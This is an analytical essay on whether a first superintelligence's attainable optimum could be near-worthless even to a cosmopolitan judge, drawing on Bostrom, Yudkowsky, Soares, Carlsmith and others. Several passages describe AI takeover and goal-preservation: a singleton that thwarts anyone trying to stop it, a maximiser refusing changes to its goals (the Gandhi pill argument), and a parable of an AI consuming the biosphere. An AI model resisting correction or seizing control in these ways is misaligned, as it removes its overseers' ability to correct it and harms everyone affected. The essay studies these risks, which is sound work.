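# Whether a First Superintelligence's Utility Maximum Can Lie at States of Low Value Even from a Cosmopolitan Standpoint

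## The claim and the terms it uses

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one narrow domain. It also excludes the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can but is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

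A superintelligence that controlled the future would push the world towards whatever state ranks highest under its goals. The claim is that this state can be nearly worthless even to a cosmopolitan judge, meaning someone ready to find value in alien or artificial minds and in ways of life that look bizarre at first. A person who disliked a future merely because it had no humans in it would not be cosmopolitan in this sense, so their objection would not support the claim.

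### Utility functions and what they rank highest

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. "Utility" here means only that, not usefulness or pleasure. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an online encyclopedia entry, presents the rule as a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number.

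The standard example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines its utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts an hour therefore counts as much as sixty that last a minute, and nothing except paperclips counts. Suppose such an agent compares three outcomes. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows how a cosmopolitan judge might score them.

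| Outcome | Agent's score | Within physical reach? | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many strange civilisations flourish across the reachable galaxies and make a few paperclips | 1 | Yes | 100 |
| All matter in the reachable galaxies becomes paperclips | 1,000 | Yes | 0 |
| All matter in the whole universe becomes paperclips | 1,000,000 | No | 0 |

The attainable optimum, or utility maximum, is the highest-scoring outcome that the agent can physically bring about. A paperclip maximizer would score highest with paperclips throughout the universe, but the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. Its utility maximum is therefore the outcome in which the galaxies it can reach have been turned into paperclips.

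The agent in this example understands the civilisations correctly, perhaps better than any historian could, and still scores them at 1. If it is unsure what its actions will lead to, it can weight each outcome's score by its probability. A coin flip between the paperclip galaxies and an empty ruin (score 0) has an expected score of 500, so the agent would take that risk rather than accept the civilisations for certain.

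*R* is the set of outcomes within reach, *U* is the agent's utility function, and *V* is the judge's valuation. The attainable optimum is the outcome in *R* with the highest *U*. In its general form, the claim is that *V* at the attainable optimum can be a tiny fraction of the highest *V* in *R*.

A further distinction separates what an agent wants for its own sake (its terminal values) from what it wants only as a means (its instrumental values). The paperclip agent wants matter and energy, good science and fast spacecraft, all of them instrumentally. The same goes for its own intelligence, which, as LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains, it would improve only because a cleverer agent gets more paperclips. (LessWrong is a discussion forum with a wiki attached, and much of this debate took place there.)

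People easily confuse the two kinds of value. On a mailing list in February 2004, Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip-making mind might start to consider what paperclips are for. It might then switch to plastic, or to report covers, which do a better job, and eventually stop fastening paper and make magnetic media instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had treated paperclips as a means to tidy papers, but for the mind under discussion they were the end.

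The distinction between terminal and instrumental values matters to the claim because a utility maximum reflects terminal values. An agent that values only paperclips might do superb science for a million years and then stop once further science would yield no more paperclips, whereas a human scientist who loves the work for itself would carry on.

### Why the word "first" matters

An agent's utility maximum is the state it steers toward, whether or not it can get there. A paperclip agent with the powers of an ordinary office worker would cause only minor trouble. The claim becomes alarming only when the agent can reach its optimum, and two of Bostrom's papers describe how that might happen.

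In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would be very powerful because it would plan better than anyone else and because of the technologies it could develop, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. "Quite possibly, it would be unrivalled", he wrote, able to bring about almost any outcome and to thwart anyone who tried to prevent it. He also thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, leaving competitors little time to catch up.

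Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named an agency in that position a singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level of a world order. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

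Rivals change the result a great deal. Suppose the paperclip agent shares the reachable galaxies with an equally strong superintelligence that wants the strange civilisations from the table. War would waste resources that both could use, so they divide the galaxies equally. Neither agent reaches the optimum it would have reached alone. The judge who gave the all-paperclip outcome 0 might now give 50, since half of the value is lost rather than all of it. If the paperclip agent comes first and becomes a singleton, there is no division, and it uses every resource to reach its own optimum.

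The first superintelligence could still have rivals, though, so Bostrom was right to say only "quite possibly". Two developers who finished within weeks of each other might produce two superintelligences, neither able to suppress the other. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom calls it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. But that forecast would also come true if a world republic formed in a thousand years, so it only slightly supports the idea that one machine will soon be in sole charge.

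### Four strengths of the claim

People who argue about worthless futures often have different claims in mind. Four are worth keeping apart:

- *Possibility*: some superintelligence could have a utility function whose attainable optimum is worthless.
- *Typicality*: nearly all randomly drawn utility functions have a worthless attainable optimum.
- *Near miss*: some utility functions that are close to good ones have a worthless attainable optimum.
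- *Forecast*: the first superintelligence that anyone actually builds will have a worthless attainable optimum.

The possibility claim is the weakest. It needs one example, such as the paperclip agent, together with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, with some caveats, an agent at any level of intelligence could pursue almost any final goal. The typicality claim is about utility functions in the abstract, so it could be true even if nobody ever built a computer.

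Some superintelligence could have its utility maximum at states of low value, but it does not follow that the first one will. To forecast that, one needs to know something about how people will build the first one, and the paperclip example provides no information about this.

Typicality does not settle the forecast either. Suppose that 40 per cent of randomly drawn utility functions had splendid optima, so that typicality was false. The forecast would still be true if the first developers used a training method that reliably produced goals from the other 60 per cent, as they might. Or suppose that typicality held for all but one function in a billion. Developers do not choose goals at random, so with enough precision they could produce the exception, and the forecast would be false. Arbital's definition distinguishes a random utility function from the utility function of a randomly chosen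 agent that actually exists.

Typicality can show how much a good result depends on aiming at the right utility function. If almost every utility function peaks somewhere worthless, a good result needs an explanation, such as competent design or some tendency of the training process towards decent goals, whereas luck might be enough if very good optima are common. The near-miss claim, that some small errors ruin everything, concerns how accurate the aim must be. It is compatible with many small errors doing little harm, so even a proof of it would not settle the forecast until someone knew which errors developers are likely to make.

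The forecast also assumes that the first superintelligence will have something like a utility function. The philosopher Adam Bales leaves this open in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, where he asks what sort of goals, "if any", an AI with human-level abilities would develop.

### From Bostrom's paperclips to Soares's puppet-shows

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice. In the first passage, he remarks that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to alter that goal. This is only the possibility claim. The second passage describes how this could happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also mentions an early form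 of the near-miss worry, the subtler danger of a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable although it has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, went much further, claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited, reliably and in detail, human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He applies this both to "the vast majority" of possible maximisers and to minds that have almost the whole of human value with one piece left out. He also addresses the cosmopolitan objection directly, saying that he would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share, but that the future will not look like that without the inheritance. By his own account, the essay itself offers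 little evidence. He says that the full defence rests on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he is for now delivering the conclusion.

The encyclopedia Arbital later worded the thesis more exactly, in two versions. *Random utility function* says that the attainable optimum of such a function has "near-null goodness with very high probability". *Cosmopolitan value* proposes the name "Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value" for the version addressed to cosmopolitans, which says that agents with random utility functions would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the achievable value, and that this would remain true if we understood exactly what was going on in their universe and tried to take a very embracing view of it. Both versions describe what is typical of random utility functions, but the first measures how much goodness an outcome has, while the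 second measures what fraction of the achievable value it reaches. An outcome counts as low in value much more easily on the second measure. For example, a universe with one flourishing planet and waste everywhere else has goodness that is hardly null, but is a minute fraction of what the same matter could have supported.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more emphasis on the forecast. He and Rob Bensinger predicted a "valueless wasteland" by default in *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far from Sufficient*. In *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*, Soares (2023) restated the view for readers who had taken him for a human chauvinist. He would consider it a win if weird artificial minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, but he expects a "bleak and desolate" future. In one of his parables, an AI fills galaxies with puppet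 shows whose speeches are intricate and all different. Nobody is there to watch them, and the AI, which never had feelings, has long since had itself taken apart. Soares says that he is stating his position, not arguing for it.

The replies to the post show how conflating the claim's four strengths obscures the disagreement. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that the literal claim was trivially true, but that it was unclear exactly what Soares was asserting and that this ambiguity hid most of the substance of the disagreement. He thought opponents such as the economist Robin Hanson would answer that they can imagine sterile outcomes like endless paperclips, but find it wildly unrealistic that AI systems would bring about anything so uninteresting. Someone who holds that view can accept that such outcomes are possible and dispute only the forecast that they will happen.

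### What "paperclips" came to mean, and why some say "squiggles"

In the general sense that Arbital records, a paperclip is any configuration of matter that we would see as worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective. Nobody in this debate expects literal paperclips. Soares's puppet-shows are paperclips in this sense. In another of LessWrong's examples, an AI whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts all available mass into computers, which are presumably paperclips too.

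The LessWrong wiki renamed its "Paperclip Maximizer" entry "Squiggle Maximizer" between September 2020 and April 2023. The new name refers to tiny molecular shapes of no interest to anyone. According to a historical note in the newer version, the name changed because many readers had taken the story to be about people who order an AI to make paperclips and get what they ordered. That would be a failure of outer alignment, in which humans give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which humans give the system some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to the humans. Squiggles illustrate this better because no one would ask an AI to make them.

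The correction fits Yudkowsky's version of the example better than Bostrom's. LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with first mentioning the idea, on a mailing list. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, which is close to the reading that the new name was meant to discourage.

The general sense of "paperclips" is convenient, but it includes a judgement about value. "The AI will fill its galaxies with paperclips" sounds like a prediction about metal objects, which an astronomer could in principle check. In the general sense, it means that whatever fills those galaxies will be worthless, which is what a cosmopolitan sceptic doubts.

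## What counts as low value from a cosmopolitan standpoint

A human might find a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of thriving but very strange minds equally alien. Judging the first worthless and the second highly valuable requires a standard of value that does not depend on familiarity. Arbital describes such a standard in two ways.

On one account, something has cosmopolitan value if we would come to value it after learning more, thinking for longer, becoming more intelligent and changing ourselves in directions we believed to be right. Our present values may not cover everything we would value by then. For example, an alien civilisation might at first seem to contain hardly anything we know how to value. Once we understood it and had tried to widen our concern, we might find its galaxy as valuable as our own.

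The other description is based on a lesson from history. People have often met strangers, found their customs repugnant or baffling, and learned much later that the strangers had good things of their own. They then call this change in their view moral progress. A cosmopolitan accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even when she cannot yet see what is valuable about them. She doesn't need a theory of what value ultimately is to accept this.

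The historical lesson is weaker when the strangers are machines. The strangers in those episodes were human, with much the same kind of brain as the people who misjudged them, so understanding had a good chance of leading to sympathy. An artificial mind may share far less with us. The reflective account does not have this limit, but nobody can carry out the reflection today, so a verdict based on it is partly a prediction about what we would conclude after it.

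### Views that are easy to mistake for it

A cosmopolitan does not favour humans as such. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are not sure they care much whether, in a billion years, our descendants or creations have two eyes or five. Biology does not matter to a cosmopolitan either. Soares believes that machines can be people and that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones.

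Cosmopolitanism does not require approving of whatever any agent wants. Someone who embraced every preference equally would have no reason to prefer a galaxy of friendly, diverse aliens to a galaxy of paperclips, since some possible agent wants each of them. Soares says that a good cosmopolitan should be happier about the aliens. In his example, a powerful species is about to wipe out a weaker one, the Fuzzies. The cosmopolitan cares about both species and protects the Fuzzies. She does not reduce her compassion for them to compromise with a species that has none.

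Soares holds that the cosmopolitan's standard of value comes from her own mind, although she cares largely about other minds. He denies that any value system is written into the universe, and adds that we would have no reason to follow one if it were. If grains of sand on some planet happened to spell out a utility function in Morse code, we would not feel bound by it.

### Five test cases

A flourishing alien civilisation clearly has value from a cosmopolitan standpoint, because its members have lives, projects and pleasures. Soares goes further than many people would. He finds it plausible that we would, on reflection, treasure even a race of crystals without feelings, provided that they had complex minds, an amazing history and a wildly weird culture.

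A universe of paperclips is a clear case of low value. Some people suspect that anyone who worries about AI values has failed to learn the cosmopolitan lesson. Arbital replies that people with this worry are cosmopolitans too, and that they predict anyone who fully understood a paperclip maximizer's universe would be as horrified as they are. On that account, the two sides care equally widely but make different predictions. This is convincing for literal paperclips, because studying them further would reveal nothing valuable in them.

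Soares's puppet shows are a harder case, designed to break the inference that an AI with complex values will produce a valuable future. In the parable, an AI engineer doubts that the system he is training will have simple values, and he takes this as good news because he values complexity. Just then the system becomes superintelligent. It burns the biosphere for fuel, strips the hydrogen from the Sun and tears apart other stars, including those of young alien civilisations. It uses the energy to stage complex, unwatched shows in which vaguely human-shaped puppets perform dances that satisfy some abstract drives it picked up in training.

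The parable shows that complexity is not enough for value, but it is less clear about what the puppets lack. Soares can't simply answer that they lack experience, because he treasures crystals that also feel nothing. He may be relying on a further difference, perhaps that the crystals deal with one another and with us while the puppets only perform. Someone who thinks all value requires experience has a simpler reason to reject the puppets, but must also deny that the crystals have value.

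In his other parable, humans meet the Ant Queen's Horde. The drones politely explain that they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether the Horde is sentient. A drone replies that the queen is, and seems puzzled that this is relevant. The humans say that surely every sentient being will see that the desires of other sentient beings matter too. The drones disagree and call this "a you thing".

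The Ant Queen deserves concern, and a cosmopolitan can wish her well even though she doesn't care about others. Soares guesses that a universe under her control would be better than an empty one, and he would be much more confident of this if the queens could experience it. Still, he suspects that he would prefer a little poorly implemented human fun to a great deal of the queen's will.

The last case, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a future in which galaxies are filled with copies of the smallest possible brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as it can, forever. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this would likely be "an incomprehensible tragedy" relative to the more complex, diverse and happy future that could have existed. They want people who care about one another and live full lives, without endlessly repeating the same experience. Cosmopolitans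 have more reason to disagree about this case than about the other four. Because all of these brains are feeling intense pleasure, concern for strangers does not settle whether the outcome has low value.

### How rival theories of value judge the cases

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only good and bad conscious experiences. Preference-satisfactionists ask whether people get what they want. People who hold an objective-list view count several basic goods, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, alongside pleasure. The three accounts have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health usually help on all of them, but these implications differ once a civilisation can design minds to order.

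| Future | Hedonist | Preference-satisfactionist | Believer in several basic goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing alien civilisation | High, if its members are happy | High, if they get what they want | High |
| Paperclips | Nothing | Nothing, unless the maximiser's own wish counts | Nothing |
| Puppet shows with no audience | Nothing | Nothing, unless the vanished AI's wish counts | Little or nothing |
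| The Ant Queen's galaxies | Whatever pleasure she gets from them | One very satisfied agent | Uncertain, probably some |
| Smallest happy brains | Perhaps the best possible | Depends on what such brains want | Much lower than a rich civilisation |

The bottom row shows the sharpest disagreement. A hedonistic utilitarian who wants the greatest total pleasure would aim for roughly this future, filled with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that such a utilitarian closely resembles a paperclip maximizer (the "Clippy" of the title). Both would like to cover the universe with one optimal pattern, and in theory both could put the atoms in existing people to better use.

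A hedonist would say that Yudkowsky and Soares call the wrong future a tragedy, because the matter that goes into libraries, friendships and slow achievement could have supported far more bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss almost the same case under the name "happiness machines" and conclude that either choice risks a serious loss. A future of happiness machines may lose nearly everything if several goods matter, while a future of rich and varied lives may be a tremendous waste if only experience matters.

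People who agree that several goods matter can still reach different verdicts, depending on how they combine them. Suppose a judge scores a future from 0 to 1 on each of four goods: happiness, knowledge, friendship and variety. The tiny brains get 1 for happiness and 0 for the rest. If she averages the scores, the future gets 0.25, so much of the value is lost but not all of it. If she multiplies them, it gets 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards multiplication as a model, and argue that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal because it lacks diversity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how they would combine the goods, and "tragedy" fits either method, since losing three quarters of an astronomical amount of value would also be tragic.

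The claim that a superintelligence's utility maximum can be nearly worthless is much easier to defend when the maximum contains no minds. A hedonist and someone who believes in several goods can both accept that paperclips and puppet shows are nearly worthless. If the maximum consists of simple, happy minds, the claim depends on a contested theory of value.

### Does a satisfied maximiser make its own universe good?

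Preference-satisfactionists have a reason to hesitate before calling even a paperclip maximizer's utility maximum low in value. In that state, the maximizer's preferences are as well satisfied as physics allows. If a good outcome is one in which agents get what they want, preference-satisfactionists need to explain why this one is not good.

One reply is that the maximiser is only one agent. The matter in the reachable galaxies could have supported trillions of beings who got most of what they wanted, and the maximiser may have killed billions of people. The objector might answer that the maximiser wants paperclips enormously. But its utility function cannot show how much it wants them or how satisfied it is, because multiplying every score in the function by a million would not change any of its choices.

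To add up satisfaction across agents, a judge has to measure it on a common scale, such as 0 for each agent's worst outcome and 1 for its best. The paperclip universe then scores 1, all from the maximizer, while a trillion aliens at the halfway mark score 500 billion. The total would change if the maximizer kept a trillion satisfied copies of itself, but it would have no reason to keep them once their matter was more useful as paperclips. Soares's puppet-master had itself taken apart for a similar reason.

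Another reply is that satisfaction matters only when someone feels it. A thermostat does not make the world better by reaching its target temperature. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this reply because he doubts that our current concepts of sentience and consciousness can carry so much moral weight, and he worries that aliens with a different mental architecture might dismiss us by a similar test. His doubt is a good reason to treat artificial agents with respect when we share a world with them, but it does not show that a galaxy of paperclips is valuable because the paperclips fulfil an unfeeling machine's goal.

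Carlsmith responds by rejecting the theory behind the objection. He thinks that pure preference utilitarianism, under which we try to satisfy everyone's preferences and have no aims of our own, fails in three cases. The first is possible people. For every possible being who would want the galaxies full of music, another would want them silent, so if all of them count, their wishes give no guidance. The second is paperclippers, since enough of them would oblige us to use all our resources to make paperclips. The third and worst is sadists, since a large enough crowd of them could make it right to torture someone, even if none of them ever found out.

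Carlsmith still thinks an agent's preferences count for something. A nice agent, in his sense, gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He thinks a traveller who woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, who had little happiness but no suffering, should mostly leave them alone, even though the traveller would much prefer a planet full of fun.

Carlsmith then imagines a human sect whose members obey the law, treat everyone kindly and spend their money on paperclips. They are also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and over several decades they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth and power. Nobody loses any rights, and everybody else keeps a generous share of resources for their own purposes, but most of the reachable universe still becomes paperclips. Carlsmith calls this "a catastrophic waste of potential", but insists that it is a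 very different kind of wrong from murdering people and taking their things. One can therefore defend an agent's right to make paperclips and still think the paperclips worthless, and the cosmopolitan claim concerns only their worth.

### Low value, no value and negative value

"Worthless", "bleak" and "tragic" can refer to very different amounts of value. Soares and Bensinger sorted futures into seven bins in the 2022 essay where they predicted a "valueless wasteland".

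| Bin | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Loses 5% or more, but is at least as good as filling all reachable space with glorious civilisations of merely human minds |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like those of typical, fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good and no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience |
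| Unconscious Meh | The same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space, but well short of the worst |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares's example of Unconscious Meh is a universe of tiny molecular squiggles, and the puppet shows would presumably belong in the same category. Neither is a dystopia. Empty space has zero value, and a galaxy of paperclips has roughly the same value unless making them causes suffering. Soares gives Strong Dystopia a probability of less than half a per cent in every scenario he considers, because something would have to work actively against human values to bring it about.

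In the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "dystopian" differently, for any scenario in which AIs pick up only a fragment of our values, such as our liking for happiness without our dislike of monotony. Under the 2022 thresholds, galaxies of tiny happy brains would be dystopian only if they were worse than nothing, which would be a strange thing to say about maximum pleasure. Conscious Meh seems closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean, though a hedonist might class the same future as Strong Utopia.

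The Meh bins also cover a very wide range, from outcomes exactly as good as nothing to outcomes almost as good as a universe full of contented people. A billion galaxies of mildly pleasant lives could be Conscious Meh, and most people would not call that worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill score futures on a scale where extinction with no morally valuable successor is 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go is 1. A future scores 0.5 if a judge would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a coin flip between those two outcomes. They call anything above 0.5 mostly great and anything above 0.9 near-best.

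A future can score very low on this scale and still be marvellous. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way scores only one twenty-billionth of the maximum, since we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. In an online *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one of the essay's writers says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow, and that our own world without any of its harm and pain might score no higher.

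Under Arbital's "tiny fraction" wording, even the ideal Milky Way society would count as low in value, though many people would gladly accept it. The paperclip and puppet-show cases support the harsher "near-null" wording.

### Whose values are these?

A critic may accept all of this and still ask why the verdict should matter. The Ant Queen would also call a universe of human art worthless. If the cosmopolitan standard exists only in human minds, it may look like another local preference.

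Soares answers that humans can hold values that are not about humans. A citizen who opposes nationalism is not a nationalist just because the opposition is hers, and a human can likewise care about ants, crystals and machines for their own sakes. He distinguishes selfish desires, such as his own liking for vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, such as his wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get whatever satisfies them. The inclusive desires still come from us, and an AI need not share them. (Whether intelligence would lead it to share them anyway is a separate dispute.) Soares thinks there could be no standard that belongs to no one.

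This answers the charge of selfishness but gives the Ant Queen no reason to agree. If Soares is right, no argument is guaranteed to give her one. That will not satisfy anyone who believes in moral facts that hold for every mind, though others will consider it unavoidable.

Robin Hanson's criticism concerns fairness. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly as follows in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, an earlier essay in the same series. People fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to kill everyone and seize power, and likelier to pursue values that lead to a future worth almost nothing. Hanson holds that both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group. Carlsmith rightly remarks that the argument depends on whether the beliefs are false. If AIs really would create a future worth almost nothing and future humans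 would not, then fearing the AIs more is not arbitrary. Hanson needs to show that AI futures would be good, or at least no worse than human ones.

Carlsmith also raises an objection that does not depend on that prediction. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence whose makers could reliably control its goals should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This counts only the wishes of presently existing humans, and means roughly what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes agreed. If by then we share the world with artificial minds that matter morally, Carlsmith argues, excluding them because they are not human would be speciesism, and excluding them because their values differ from ours would be a reason to exclude many humans too. The objection has force, because a cosmopolitan who leaves artificial minds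 out of the decision has to explain why caring about them does not include giving them a say.

Cosmopolitans can also disagree about which beings count, and by how much. The pseudonymous writer pleiotroth gives an example in *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*. Alice and Bob, who love each other and have identical tastes, share a house with two chickens. Alice thinks a human matters ten times as much as a chicken, while Bob thinks all four matter equally. Each imagines taking over the universe, dividing control of it in the way they consider fair, and letting everyone pass on part of their share. Each human gives 40 per cent of their share to the other, 10 per cent to the house and 10 per cent to the chickens. The chickens give nothing away.

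Under Alice's rule, each human gets about 36 per cent of the universe and each chicken gets 9 per cent. Under Bob's, each human gets 20 per cent and each chicken gets 27.5 per cent, so sacrificing a human to save a chicken would count as an improvement. Alice finds this horrifying. She would rather have Bob take over as a selfish despot than as a cosmopolitan, because his selfish wishes are so close to hers. Even kind and well-informed people, then, may not share a single cosmopolitan ranking of futures. Alice and Bob would both still be appalled by a universe of paperclips, in which neither the humans nor the chickens get anything.

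## Whether a superintelligence could hold any goal, or would come to hold good ones

According to the orthogonality thesis, on which the possibility claim depends, an intelligent machine need not have good goals. Many people who hear about paperclip maximizers object that a mind clever enough to dismantle galaxies would be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. The inference from intelligence to goodness seems to come naturally. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) found that people who consider a machine intelligent also tend to expect it to understand morality and to want to act on it. That finding is about people's expectations, which machines might not meet.

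### What the thesis claims

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that an agent that intelligently pursues paperclips is possible, because making paperclips is a problem an intelligent agent can solve. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special defect, and that its thinking need be no more complicated than making paperclips requires.

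The difference between the weak and strong forms matters when AIs compete to become the first superintelligence. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could exist only if a defect in its mind kept it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the same defect made it bad at science. The weak form would then be true and the strong form false. The machine would probably lose to rivals without the defect, so it would be unlikely to become the first superintelligence.

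Both forms use "intelligence" in a narrow sense, by which Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and Bostrom does not dispute it. But the man could still plan brilliantly, and skill at planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

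Some philosophers prefer a richer definition of "intelligence" that excludes anything that makes paperclips for their own sake. But as Arbital notes, a machine that can enclose stars to collect their energy is just as dangerous whatever it is called. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the missing ability wisdom, meaning the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. The paper cites the orthogonality thesis as a reason to think that intelligence does not bring wisdom, so it adds a useful term but no independent support for the thesis.

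The orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, as Stuart Armstrong concedes in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), a defence of it aimed mainly at philosophers. Both that paper and Arbital exclude several kinds of goal from the thesis.

| Goal | Reason for excluding it |
|---|---|
| Make a cryptographic code computed from the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible | Nobody could work out how to do it |
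| Make the number of apples on a table even and odd at once | It contradicts itself |
| Become an idiot | An agent that succeeded would not stay intelligent |
| Anything that takes the agent five years to check each time | The agent could never act in time |
| Make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips | It dictates how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve |

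None of these exclusions rules out paperclips or puppet shows.

Particular designs can be more restricted. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with huge but finite computing power, can only have goals about what reaches it through its senses, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rewrite it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that, for any given goal, at least one design could hold it, so we can't infer from it which goals a particular design could hold.

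### The arguments in its favour

The simplest argument is based on the number of possible minds. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, although their brains are nearly identical. All human minds form a tight cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and the claim that some possible mind wants only paperclips is true if even one of them describes such a mind.

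The vast number of possible minds does not by itself show that an intelligent mind could hold any goal. The same reasoning would imply that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many. Arbital accepts that the size of the space proves little by itself, and uses it to challenge people who think of AI as a single unfamiliar tribe and ask what the tribe wants.

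A better argument begins with an alien who credibly offers us a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat, do research and keep the peace where that helped. We would need to estimate how many paperclips a given plan would produce and find a plan that produces a lot. Neither task is harder for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, so such an agent could plan at least as well as we could for pay.

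This shows that making paperclips is no harder to pursue than other goals, but it might be harder to keep as a goal, because a mind that can rewrite itself might drop it at the first opportunity. Arbital acknowledges that special difficulties in keeping an unkind goal would count against the thesis.

One argument that a superintelligence would keep its original goals uses a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. He refuses a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people, because he expects murders to follow if he takes it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to rewrite itself to care about living beings, because its future self would make fewer paperclips. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more everyday example in a summary of his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason to keep that desire,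 since without it he might join the other side.

The same reasoning does not protect false beliefs. A mind that thinks the sky is green still has a reason to look up, because accurate beliefs help it get whatever it wants. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, can normally expect a change of goal to result in fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions where an agent would have reason to change its goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or delete a rarely relevant part of its utility function to save storage. It might also have wanted all along to become more compassionate.

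The Gandhi argument assumes that the agent knows its own goal, can foresee what a change would do and controls how it changes. People often meet none of these conditions, which may be why their goals drift. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be drives like hunger, which we do not revise. This fits poorly with Gandhi's fasts for political causes. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and machines may differ in this respect, seems safer.

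A further argument draws on David Hume's observation that no list of facts leads to a conclusion about what one ought to do unless an "ought" is already among the premises. "The Sun is shining" supports "I ought to go outside" only if one also assumes that sunshine is worth having. The orthogonality thesis needs only the weaker claim that one can answer a large class of factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, without deciding what is good. A paperclip maximizer could correctly calculate that a person's atoms would make paperclips, and take the person apart, without making any judgment about the value of human life. There could still be a true morality, but the machine's behavior would not show whether there is one.

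*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this separation. On its account, perception and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That is plausible for organisms. A machine also has to choose which facts to investigate, because there are too many to learn, so its intelligence may need some values too. But those values may not have to be good ones. A desire for paperclips could guide the choice, leading the machine to study metallurgy, then physics, then politics, as each became useful.

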